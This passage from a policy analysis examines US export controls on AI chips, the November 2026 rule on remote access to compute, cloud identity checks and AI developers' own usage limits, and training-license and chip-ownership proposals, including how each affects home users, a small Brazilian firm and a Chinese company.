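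The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its data center chips with slower links. The RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month, exceeded the TPP threshold but had no such link, so the rule did not cover it.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed condition, and the RTX 4090 became the first gaming card the control covered. The change took effect on November 17. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes it as an effort to close loopholes.

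BIS also created an exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for gaming cards and similar products. A seller notifies the government of a planned shipment, and officials decide within 25 days whether it may go ahead or needs a license. A 2024 correction, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, limited NAC to China, other arms-embargoed countries and companies headquartered there. It created a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), that covered other restricted destinations and required no notice. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing*, ACA excludes data center chips above the main threshold.

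Nvidia has mostly designed around the threshold in China. It made two special versions of the RTX 5090 for the Chinese market, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026). The first, the 5090 D, has a TPP of about 4,750.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended chip licensing to the whole world and controlled the weights of some closed models. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) sets out the rule's generous exception for smaller buyers. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The buyer had to sign a certification, and the seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipment. Arms-embargoed countries,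 Macau and companies with headquarters there could not use the exception.

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. That rule had moved a 2023 license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad into its own worldwide scheme, so exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS issued on May 31, confirmed that it did. In the guidance, BIS also told legitimate data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using chips they already had.

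In between, the Bureau of Industry and Security had relaxed the rule for China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, has officials consider license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory, meets both conditions.

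The seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the customer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

This easing applies only to chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send them to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, so an office in Singapore faces a stricter policy than its parent in Shanghai.

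The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add countries. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries, and transfers within each of the five countries, so a Brazilian firm cannot avoid it by buying from a Brazilian dealer.

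Ordering from a manufacturer in Asia may not help either. BIS kept the worldwide reach of a provision covering foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

Small Brazilian buyers are worse off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded. That rule would have let them buy hundreds of H100s a year with a signed form. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule removes several old exceptions, and the small-purchase exception is probably among them. BIS's summary of the five-country requirement describes one exclusion, for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the seller reports the transactions.

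That exclusion matters for whether AI use moves to hosted services. An American cloud company can bring H100s into a data center in São Paulo without a license, but a local firm needs a license to get two for its own office.

The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies now but BIS can still revise it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

### Chip limits and cluster limits

The 4,800 threshold applies to a single chip, though people often confuse it with much larger numbers in the same body of rules. Two RTX 5080s in one computer have a combined TPP of 7,200, but the control does not cover them because neither card reaches 4,800.

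The November 2026 rule also has a limit of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, on the computing power that a data center, or a group of linked data centers, supplies to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Two A100s for a small Brazilian firm come to about 10,000 TPP, less than a thousandth of that limit, but they still need a license because each chip is over 4,800 TPP and the destination is Brazil.

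The chip threshold does not limit how many chips an American company may own in the United States, so it is not a ban on large amounts of computing.

### Whether a gaming card for Brazil needs a license

The RTX 5090's TPP of 6,700 puts it in the controlled category, which the five-country requirement covers. Whether a Brazilian buyer needs a license therefore depends on the ACA exception, which is designed for powerful chips not meant for data centers.

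BIS's 2024 version of the ACA exception applied to two groups of countries that were then under license requirements. Brazil and the other four were in neither group. If BIS has not extended the exception to them, a seller needs a license to send a single RTX 5090 to a gamer in São Paulo, unless the buyer has a US parent company.

BIS probably did not intend that result. Saudi Arabia was in one of the two groups, and it would be odd to let gaming cards go there freely while holding them back from Brazil. But that is an inference from how the rules fit together, and sellers cannot rely on it. They can check section 740.8 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lists the destinations for both exceptions.

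The answer affects only the top of the range. The control does not cover the RTX 5080 or any weaker gaming card, in Brazil or elsewhere. It also does not cover high-memory laptops or small desktops like the DGX Spark, as long as the maker does not sell them for data centers.

### How sellers have reacted

Sellers may stop sales that the rules permit, because a mistake can bring penalties and one lost sale costs them little. Nvidia has reportedly halted shipments of servers to Southeast Asia, where four of the five countries are. Such a halt hurts both the region's data center operators and firms that want their own servers. If it lasts, hosting companies there will have less capacity to offer, so lost hardware sales are less likely to turn into hosted use nearby. Customers could still use a hosted service in another country.

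The clearest reaction in the United States has been Micro Center's identity check and no-export pledge for RTX 5090 buyers. TechSpot describes a customer who had to let the store scan a driver's license to buy a complete PC with the card inside. The pledge form requires buyers to state that the computer is for personal or business use in the United States, or to name the actual user. Some customers also claimed that the store refuses to sell anyone a second RTX 5090.

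The form appears to be the store's own precaution, not a federal limit on owning the card. TechSpot doubts it would be enforceable, since a buyer might resell the computer years later to someone who takes it abroad. The export rules can matter to the owner when reselling, because selling the card to an overseas customer is an export.

### Bills that would make chips report their location

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The bill would also have the government study whether chips need further security mechanisms.

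One way to verify a chip's location is to time a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in northern China, but it cannot give the chip's address.

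The bill as introduced defines its scope by export category, not by use, so it would cover gaming cards with a total processing performance above 4,800 as well as data center chips. It would apply only to exports, so cards sold in the United States would not need the feature. But Nvidia might find it cheaper to build one version for every market, and then American buyers would get the feature too.

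Verifying a chip's location would not reveal what its owner runs on it, and would not by itself push anyone to a hosted service. If the chip had to answer signals regularly, though, verification could be a problem for people who keep a machine offline on purpose, such as a clinic with patient records. A later requirement that let an outsider disable a chip remotely would be a much bigger change, since the outsider could then stop local inference.

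### What the rules mean for the three cases

None of the rules in this section cover a US home user with a gaming PC, who could even buy an H100. If export controls reduce foreign demand, they probably lower US chip prices slightly, although smugglers who buy at retail push prices up.

Whether the control covers the small Brazilian firm's server depends on what the firm wants it for. If it wants to run gpt-oss-120B for its staff, the usual purchase would be the two-A100 server that Pan and colleagues priced at $30,000. That server now needs a license. The seller has to apply for it, and many probably won't bother for an order of two chips.

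The firm can instead buy a 128 GB laptop or a DGX Spark without a license and run the same model more slowly, particularly when several employees use it at once. A firm that needs to serve dozens of people, or run one of the trillion-parameter models, has no equally good alternative, so it will either apply for a license or use a hosted service. The rule therefore pushes some Brazilian firms, mainly those with heavy workloads, toward hosted services and gives American cloud companies an advantage in serving them.

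A company headquartered in China faces the strictest rules wherever it operates. Its offices in China may receive H200s if BIS approves the application. BIS will normally refuse applications from its subsidiaries abroad for any data center chip above the threshold.

Chinese companies at home and abroad can, however, buy gaming cards under the NAC exception, subject to the 25-day notice. Weaker consumer machines need no license. Employees of a Chinese company can therefore run small models on their own computers fairly easily, but a large internal server is hard to get legally. Until November, companies usually got around this by remotely using American chips in another country.

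### Whether a fixed limit loses its force

The 4,800 threshold dates from 2022. The best models that run on hardware below it, such as the 128 GB laptop, have improved greatly since then, so a buyer who can't get a data center chip today gives up much less than one who couldn't get one in 2024.

If that continues, a hardware limit will push fewer people to hosted services each year, because more of the AI they want to use will run on machines they can buy freely. Even if BIS lowered the threshold to a TPP of 2,400, the control would not cover the DGX Spark or the Apple laptop. A rule aimed at local inference would have to take memory into account, and would then apply to ordinary high-end computers.

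Defenders of the limits can reply that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never meant them to control what one person runs at home. BIS says the November rule is meant to deny computing power sufficient to train or run advanced models in data centers. Developing a leading model, serving it to millions of users, and running large numbers of agents each take thousands of chips working together. More efficient software also helps owners of large clusters, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them and someone with a laptop.

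This is a good defense of the controls as a way to slow Chinese AI development. It also concedes that a limit designed for large clusters does little to move individuals off their own machines.

Hardware progress partly offsets the effect. TPP rose about 15 percent from the RTX 4080 to its successor, the RTX 5080, from about 3,100 to about 3,600. After two more increases of that size, the next-to-top gaming card would almost reach the 4,800 threshold, and after three it would exceed it. A fixed threshold therefore gradually covers more of the gaming range, even as it becomes less of an obstacle to running a good model. BIS extended the ACA exception to gamers in Brazil, so they would not notice the wider coverage. Americans would notice it only if shops asked for identification on more cards.

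## Checking whether cloud rules leave the hosted route open

People who lose access to hardware can move to a hosted service only if one will accept them. Renting chips and using a hosted model need separate checks because different rules apply. Government controls mainly cover rented compute, while the tightest limits on hosted models come from the companies that own them.

### The position before November 2026

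In January 2009 BIS advised that its export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through grid or cloud services, and repeated this in 2014. With these services, the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of a calculation. BIS treated hosted software similarly. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and got no code, license key or controlled technology.

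The cloud opinions left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad that they could not buy, and the software opinions apply well to a hosted model. However, data centers already had to know something about their customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (February 2026) describes risk-based compliance checks as a condition of access to controlled chips.

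### How the new control works

The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom without declaring cloud computing an export. It controls the movement of chips and makes permission depend on whom the chips will serve. Suppose a data center in Japan orders 2,000 H100s. Its supplier needs a license if all of these are true:

- the supplier has "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips;
- the data center will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to the customers in question;
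- those customers, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran;
- the work is not a commercial recommender system.

Under the export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a supplier's deliberate failure to look. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires exporters, chip foundries and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from the listed countries.

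The threshold applies to one data center or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that sites are linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The threshold seems to count all customers from listed countries together, but the descriptions differ. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies", while Wiley's alert refers to computing power for "an entity". If customers are counted together, a Shanghai start-up that rents eight chips could lose them because a larger Chinese tenant in the same data center has used up the allowance.

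Users' nationality doesn't affect the headquarters test. A Chinese engineer at a German company can use its rented chips freely, but the Munich subsidiary of a Chinese company counts toward the limit.

BIS exempted recommender systems, the programs that pick which products or posts to show someone, because it sees no comparable security threat in how online retailers and social media companies use them. To use the exemption, a data center operator has to know what its customer runs, which cloud companies find much harder to determine than who the customer is.

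The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If the Japanese data center takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, its operator needs a license for the change of use, even if someone else imported the chips. Export rules usually exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this control does not exempt such servers.

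Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. An application in progress does not appear to be enough. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case and has not announced a presumption of refusal. The public comment period closes on January 19, which leaves BIS four weeks to change the rule before the deadline.

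### How much AI fits under the threshold

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, but only about 200 of the newer B300s, which are much faster at 4-bit arithmetic. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that the start-up INF Tech used in Indonesia total about 90 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold.

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published one day's traffic on its own service, which helps estimate how much such a cluster can handle. An average of about 1,800 H800s processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links but the same TPP. At the same rate per chip, 760 chips would handle about 325 billion tokens a day, input and output combined, or about 265 billion if the operator had to keep enough chips for the busiest hours.

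At a million tokens a month per person, which is light use, that would serve eight to ten million people. At 100 million a month, the rate for someone who runs agents heavily, it would serve 80,000 to 100,000. The estimate could easily be off several-fold. More than half of DeepSeek's input came from a cache, so it took little compute to process. A larger model would produce fewer tokens, and newer software would produce more.

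Even so, ordinary business use falls far below the limit. A Chinese company with 10,000 employees, all running agents at the heavy rate, would use about an eighth of the limit.

Training a model uses up the allowance much faster. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. On 760 H800s, the same run would take about five months, and many newer models need far more computing power than V3.

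A limit on each site also restricts training more than inference. Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly, so they need to be in one place or on a fast network. Requests to a finished model are independent, so a customer could split them between two competing data centers. Going by Morrison Foerster's description, those data centers would probably not be linked.

### Whether a hosted answer counts as computing power

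A company that sends questions to a hosted model never controls a chip, but chips somewhere process those questions. The rule's wording supports reading it either as covering this use or as leaving it out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, supplied "to or for" a listed company. It also says it wants to keep chips in data centers from being used for "training or running" advanced models. Someone who buys answers in bulk arguably has indirect access to computing power, and the host is running a model for them.

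On the other hand, BIS says it aims to limit these companies' remote access to large volumes of semiconductors, which sounds like rented chips. TPP also fits a block of reserved hardware much better than a shared service. A host's chip may work on requests from 64 customers at once, and it is unclear how much of the chip's TPP to assign to each. The older opinions on hosted software support the same reading, since Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows BIS's previous position but does not entirely overturn it.

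The recommender exception doesn't settle whether the rule covers more than rented compute. A Chinese retailer may run its recommender on rented chips, so BIS would have needed the exception even if the rule covered only rented compute.

The control probably applies to rented compute and does not affect a Chinese company buying a normal volume of answers from a hosted model. A host that sells mostly to Chinese companies can be less sure that it is unaffected, because its customers' combined use might pass the threshold, so it would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

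The rule has a clearer effect on Chinese developers that rent chips abroad to serve their own models. The developer is then the customer for the computing power, even if all its users are in São Paulo or Ohio. Its service could slow down, become more expensive or close. If it closed, users outside China would lose one host, though another company could run the model for them if it is open-weight.

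### Chips in American data centers

The remote-access control applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips that an American cloud company installs in Virginia. The rule has therefore narrowed the gap for clouds in third countries but not for clouds in the United States, where a Chinese company can still rent chips unless the provider refuses or another restriction, such as a sanctions listing, applies.

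Three measures bear on that gap, and none is law.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American companies that rent out servers and storage, known as infrastructure as a service. These companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", so it would have applied to rented compute but probably not to a chatbot whose operator chooses the model.

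The reporting duty for AI training relied on an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks relied mainly on an order from January 2021. The department does not appear to have issued a final version of either part.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access to an item as it controls exports of the item itself. That would give BIS clear authority over data centers inside the United States. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have voted on it. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a bill pending there on November 17, probably this one. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

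The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 is milder. It would let cloud companies report their suspicions about customers but would not require them to. The bill would not in itself shut anyone out, and it too lapses in January if Congress does not pass it.

One KYC duty is already in force. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s under the January 2026 policy must vet its renters as a condition of the US license, although no general US rule requires cloud companies in the United States to do the same.

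### Limits that companies set themselves

For hosted models, company policy matters more than law. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves, which leaves out mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from unlisted places. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. These policies apply from the first request, with no equivalent of the 12 million TPP threshold.

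Identity checks affect a much wider group. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organizations to verify themselves to use some of its most advanced models through its API, which requires one person's government-issued ID. The check takes minutes, but people may object to it on privacy grounds or lack an ID that OpenAI accepts.

Nvidia has also set limits of its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on November 7 that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. This limit came before the BIS rule and depends on revenue rather than TPP. A small data center with mostly Chinese customers might be well under the TPP threshold and still fail Nvidia's test, while a very large one could pass Nvidia's test but still need a license.

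Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive the following week after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. That probably makes the company less likely to relax the limit.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on rented compute | Effect on hosted models |
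|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access control | In force; existing services have until February 17, 2027 | License needed above 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries, outside the US | Uncertain, probably none at normal volumes |
| Screening by H200 buyers in China | In force | Buyer must vet remote users | Depends on who counts as a remote user |
| 2024 KYC proposal | Apparently never finalized | Identity checks on foreign customers of US clouds | Probably none |
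| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | BIS could require licenses, including for US data centers | Depends on the rules BIS then wrote |
| Cloud Security Act | Proposed | Voluntary reporting | Voluntary reporting at most |
| Model companies' own terms | In force | None | Refusal by country or ownership, and some ID checks |

### When checks push people the other way

All of these measures make remote AI harder for some people to use, so they can push people toward local machines, the opposite of the predicted shift. How often that happens depends on how easy the alternatives are. A person who will not show a passport to OpenAI can buy a graphics card for several thousand dollars or spend a few minutes signing up with another host. Signing up is so much easier that an identity check at one company should mostly move people to other hosted services, and often to open-weight models,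 which many companies offer. It would push people to local machines only if nearly every host made the same check, or if they already owned a suitable machine.

Nobody seems to have measured how many users have left an AI service over an identity check. The nearest evidence comes from American state laws that require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) compared search traffic in states with and without such laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, searches for a large site that did not comply rose by nearly half, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by about a quarter.

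People there avoided the check by going to a competitor or disguising their location. AI users have less to be embarrassed about, so fewer would probably leave, but those who did would have similar choices.

Businesses that are barred from the cloud altogether may have to run their own computing instead. *Cloud ban puts Macau at competitive disadvantage in regional AI race* (Diputado, June 2026) reports that Macau's data residency laws bar its casino resorts from using standard public cloud services, so the resorts have had to build expensive computing facilities in their own data centers. The cause was a local privacy rule rather than a compute control, and casinos can afford servers that a small firm cannot.

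The Macau resorts show that a strict enough cloud rule can push companies to hardware they own. They are also an awkward case for American policy, because another government keeps them off the cloud while the US requires a license to send Macau the advanced chips they would use instead.

Large renters can also move to providers outside the United States. A KYC rule that covered only American clouds would give foreign customers a reason to choose a European, Gulf or Chinese provider, and American providers would lose both the business and the customer information the rule would have collected. The November rule partly avoids this by applying to American chips abroad, but it can't cover a data center that runs on Chinese chips.

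The rule may have made remote AI cheaper for customers not from the listed countries. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the rule appeared, that Asian data centers are trying to rent spare capacity to American buyers, and that rental prices have dipped. The report relies on three people, one of whom runs a marketplace for such equipment, and covers little more than a week.

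If this holds up, the control is pushing non-Chinese users toward rented compute by making it cheaper. The effect could fade if the halt in server shipments to Southeast Asia lasts. The halt covers machines from Dell, Supermicro and other makers, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026).

### The dispute over the rules

The main argument for the remote-access control is consistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses to let most Chinese companies buy advanced chips abroad, and that refusal achieves little if they can use the same chips over the internet. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, gives closing this gap as the rule's purpose. The dangers BIS lists include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS also threatens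 import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

Supporters can add that the threshold exempts almost everyone, since no home user and hardly any small business will ever rent 760 H100s. The measure is much narrower than the 2024 KYC proposal, which would have required cloud companies to check ordinary foreign customers too.

The industry's objections are mainly about uncertainty. Morrison Foerster tells operators to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, and calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The data centers in those deployments relied on advice that BIS had given twice. Companies that signed long contracts with Chinese customers under the old position now have three months to get a license or face unspecified penalties.

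Cloud providers also fear losing revenue. One told reporters that Nvidia's 51 percent quota "will definitely hurt business". Lost revenue is a weak argument against a security rule meant to stop some of that business. The uncertainty caused by unclear definitions is a better argument, because it makes operators refuse customers whom the rule allows. A data center that can't tell whether its small Chinese tenants count toward a combined total has a strong incentive to drop them all. Clearer definitions in the final rule would reduce this problem without weakening the control on large clusters.

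### What remains open to each user

Cloud rules do not prevent a US home user with a gaming PC from using hosted services. The only likely obstacle is an ID check for a particular model, and the user can switch to another host or keep running a model at home. ID checks give this user a small reason to stay local, while the dip in rental prices, if it reaches consumers, gives them a small reason to use hosted services.

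The small Brazilian firm can also use every route that doesn't require owning an advanced chip. The remote-access control does not apply to a company headquartered in Brazil, and both OpenAI and Anthropic serve the country. If a Chinese group had bought the firm, however, its purchases of rented compute would count toward a data center's threshold, and Anthropic would refuse to serve it. An independent firm that can't get a license for its two-A100 server can still rent compute or use a hosted model, so the prediction holds up well here.

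The claim that the hosted route stays open is weak for the company headquartered in China. The main American developers of closed models refuse to serve it, whether at home or through a foreign subsidiary. It may legally rent chips abroad, but only from a provider that stays below the threshold or obtains a license, and many providers may now prefer not to deal with it. The law in principle also lets it use American data centers, but a provider worried about Congress has little reason to accept a new Chinese customer.

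This company can still use a Chinese company's hosted service, an open-weight model from a foreign host willing to sell to it, or a model small enough to run on the gaming cards and laptops it can still buy. American rules have restricted its hosted options more than its local ones, at least for models that can run on a desktop-sized machine.

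## Judging licensing proposals: training runs, chip ownership and model weights

Licensing proposals could affect people the chip and cloud rules do not cover, because some would apply inside the United States and others would apply to the models themselves. Training licenses, limits on chip ownership and controls on weights would affect local inference differently.

### What is already law

Very little regulation is in force. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names three state laws his company supported: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. All three are transparency laws, which broadly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

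An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release. Taking part is voluntary, and lobbying reportedly shortened the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

None of these measures requires a developer to ask permission. The rest of this section covers bills, drafts and essays, plus one control on model weights that the US government created in 2025 and removed in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

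### Licenses to train

Two proposals from leading American developers appeared on November 30, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry.

Amodei's testing proposal comes closest to a license. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could then block a release, or even an internal training run. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

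OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as an agreement among AI labs. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the proposal also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks it amounts to having no limits.

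Both proposals would impose requirements on the companies that build frontier models but not on people who download models, so they could affect home users only by changing the supply of open-weight models.

That supply depends on companies that train models and give them away. Mandatory testing would delay some releases and would probably stop more open releases than closed ones. A closed developer can count monitoring and account bans among its safeguards, but a developer that publishes weights has to show the model is safe without them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report written with the House select committee on China, says anyone can strip the safeguards from one leading open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

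In his June essay, Amodei proposes testing models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so the number of models tested would depend on where Congress set the threshold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations. That is a twentieth of 10^26, the threshold BIS used in its 2025 control on model weights. At that threshold, most models that fit on a home machine would probably escape testing.

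A training license could also make local models more attractive. If it slowed closed developers but not open ones, the gap between their models would shrink. The best open-weight models were about four months behind in early 2026, so a two-month delay for closed models alone would halve the gap.

The gap might shrink by less than that, because some open-weight developers rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Slower progress at the frontier would leave them with weaker models to copy. Amodei also pairs his speed limits with tighter chip controls on China and action against distillation, to keep Chinese developers from catching up.

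Critics disagree about whether Amodei's plans are too strict or too weak. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Safety advocates, however, attacked a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the bill would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

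In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim argues that the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Because its bar is so high, the draft would rarely keep a small open-weight model from home users.

Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. A training license therefore looks unlikely to affect anyone's choice between local and hosted AI in 2027.

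The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A new model on the scale of gpt-oss-120B would be five times over the limit. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward it.

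People could keep using existing models, since the agreement aims to preserve safe uses of current AI. It would also freeze both closed and open models, so a downloaded model would stop falling further behind the best hosted one. As hardware improved, more of the best existing open-weight models would fit on home machines. The strictest proposal's effect on training could therefore favor local use.

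### Limits on owning chips

The same agreement is the clearest proposal to restrict privately held chips. Participating governments would locate existing AI chips, partly through mandatory reporting, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The Chip Security Act is the closest American bill, but it would apply only to exported chips.

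Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,184, and the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700:

*253,184 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 37.8*

An owner could therefore have up to 37 of these cards in one place. Exceeding the limit would take 38 cards, which cost about $250,000 at November's price of $6,599 each. They would draw about 22 kilowatts at full load, roughly what a dozen ordinary American wall circuits can supply. The limit wouldn't affect gamers, but it would affect university laboratories, small AI companies, the smaller third-party hosts and businesses with large servers of their own.

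The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 GB, which matters more for inference. It would take forty RTX 5090s to reach it, so gaming cards would reach the processing limit first. The server of sixteen A100s that Pan and colleagues matched to Kimi K2 has less than a third of the permitted processing power, but if each chip has 80 GB, its memory is exactly at the limit. Three linked Mac Studios with 512 GB each would exceed the limit if the agreement counted Apple's shared memory as accelerator memory, and their owner would be one of the few individuals affected.

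Owners above the limit would have to move their chips to a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access. Owners could still run existing models there. This would move local inference into data centers by law. The result would be closer to rented compute than to a hosted service, because the owner would still choose the model.

The small Brazilian firm's two A100s have a combined TPP of about 10,000 and at most 160 GB of memory, far below both limits. A Chinese company with a large internal server would be subject to the limit even if all its chips were made in China, since the agreement would apply to both countries.

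This assessment changes if the limit falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's to provide the same assurance. The table applies that rate to the processing limit.

| Years after the start | Limit (TPP) | What would exceed it |
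|---|---|---|
| 0 | 253,000 | 38 RTX 5090s |
| 1 | 84,000 | 13 RTX 5090s |
| 2 | 28,000 | 5 RTX 5090s |
| 3 | 9,400 | 2 RTX 5090s, or the Brazilian firm's two A100s |
| 4 | 3,100 | One RTX 5090 or RTX 5080 |
| 5 | 1,000 | One DGX Spark |
| 6 | 350 | One laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip |

A sudden advance could shorten this schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance of that size would lower the limit from 38 cards to 6.

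They do not propose to follow this table. They write that consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous" if the trend continued, that nobody knows whether governments could monitor them, and that monitoring them would not be morally desirable. Instead, they propose restricting research that makes training more efficient, so that the limit can stay high. They regret this part of the plan but call it necessary.

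Anyone who accepts their premises therefore has to restrict research, monitor home computers or let the limit lose its effect. Opponents can object that a government with a chip registry and a falling threshold might choose to monitor home computers, whatever the drafters wanted. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of the plan could be misused for authoritarian ends. They reply that without an agreement, as few as one to ten people may control superintelligence, and they propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared international control.

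Scher and colleagues also concede that no government is ready to sign. Even their plan to stop superintelligence would at first leave home machines alone, as long as no dangerous model is available to download. If an existing model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, they say, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

### The control on closed weights

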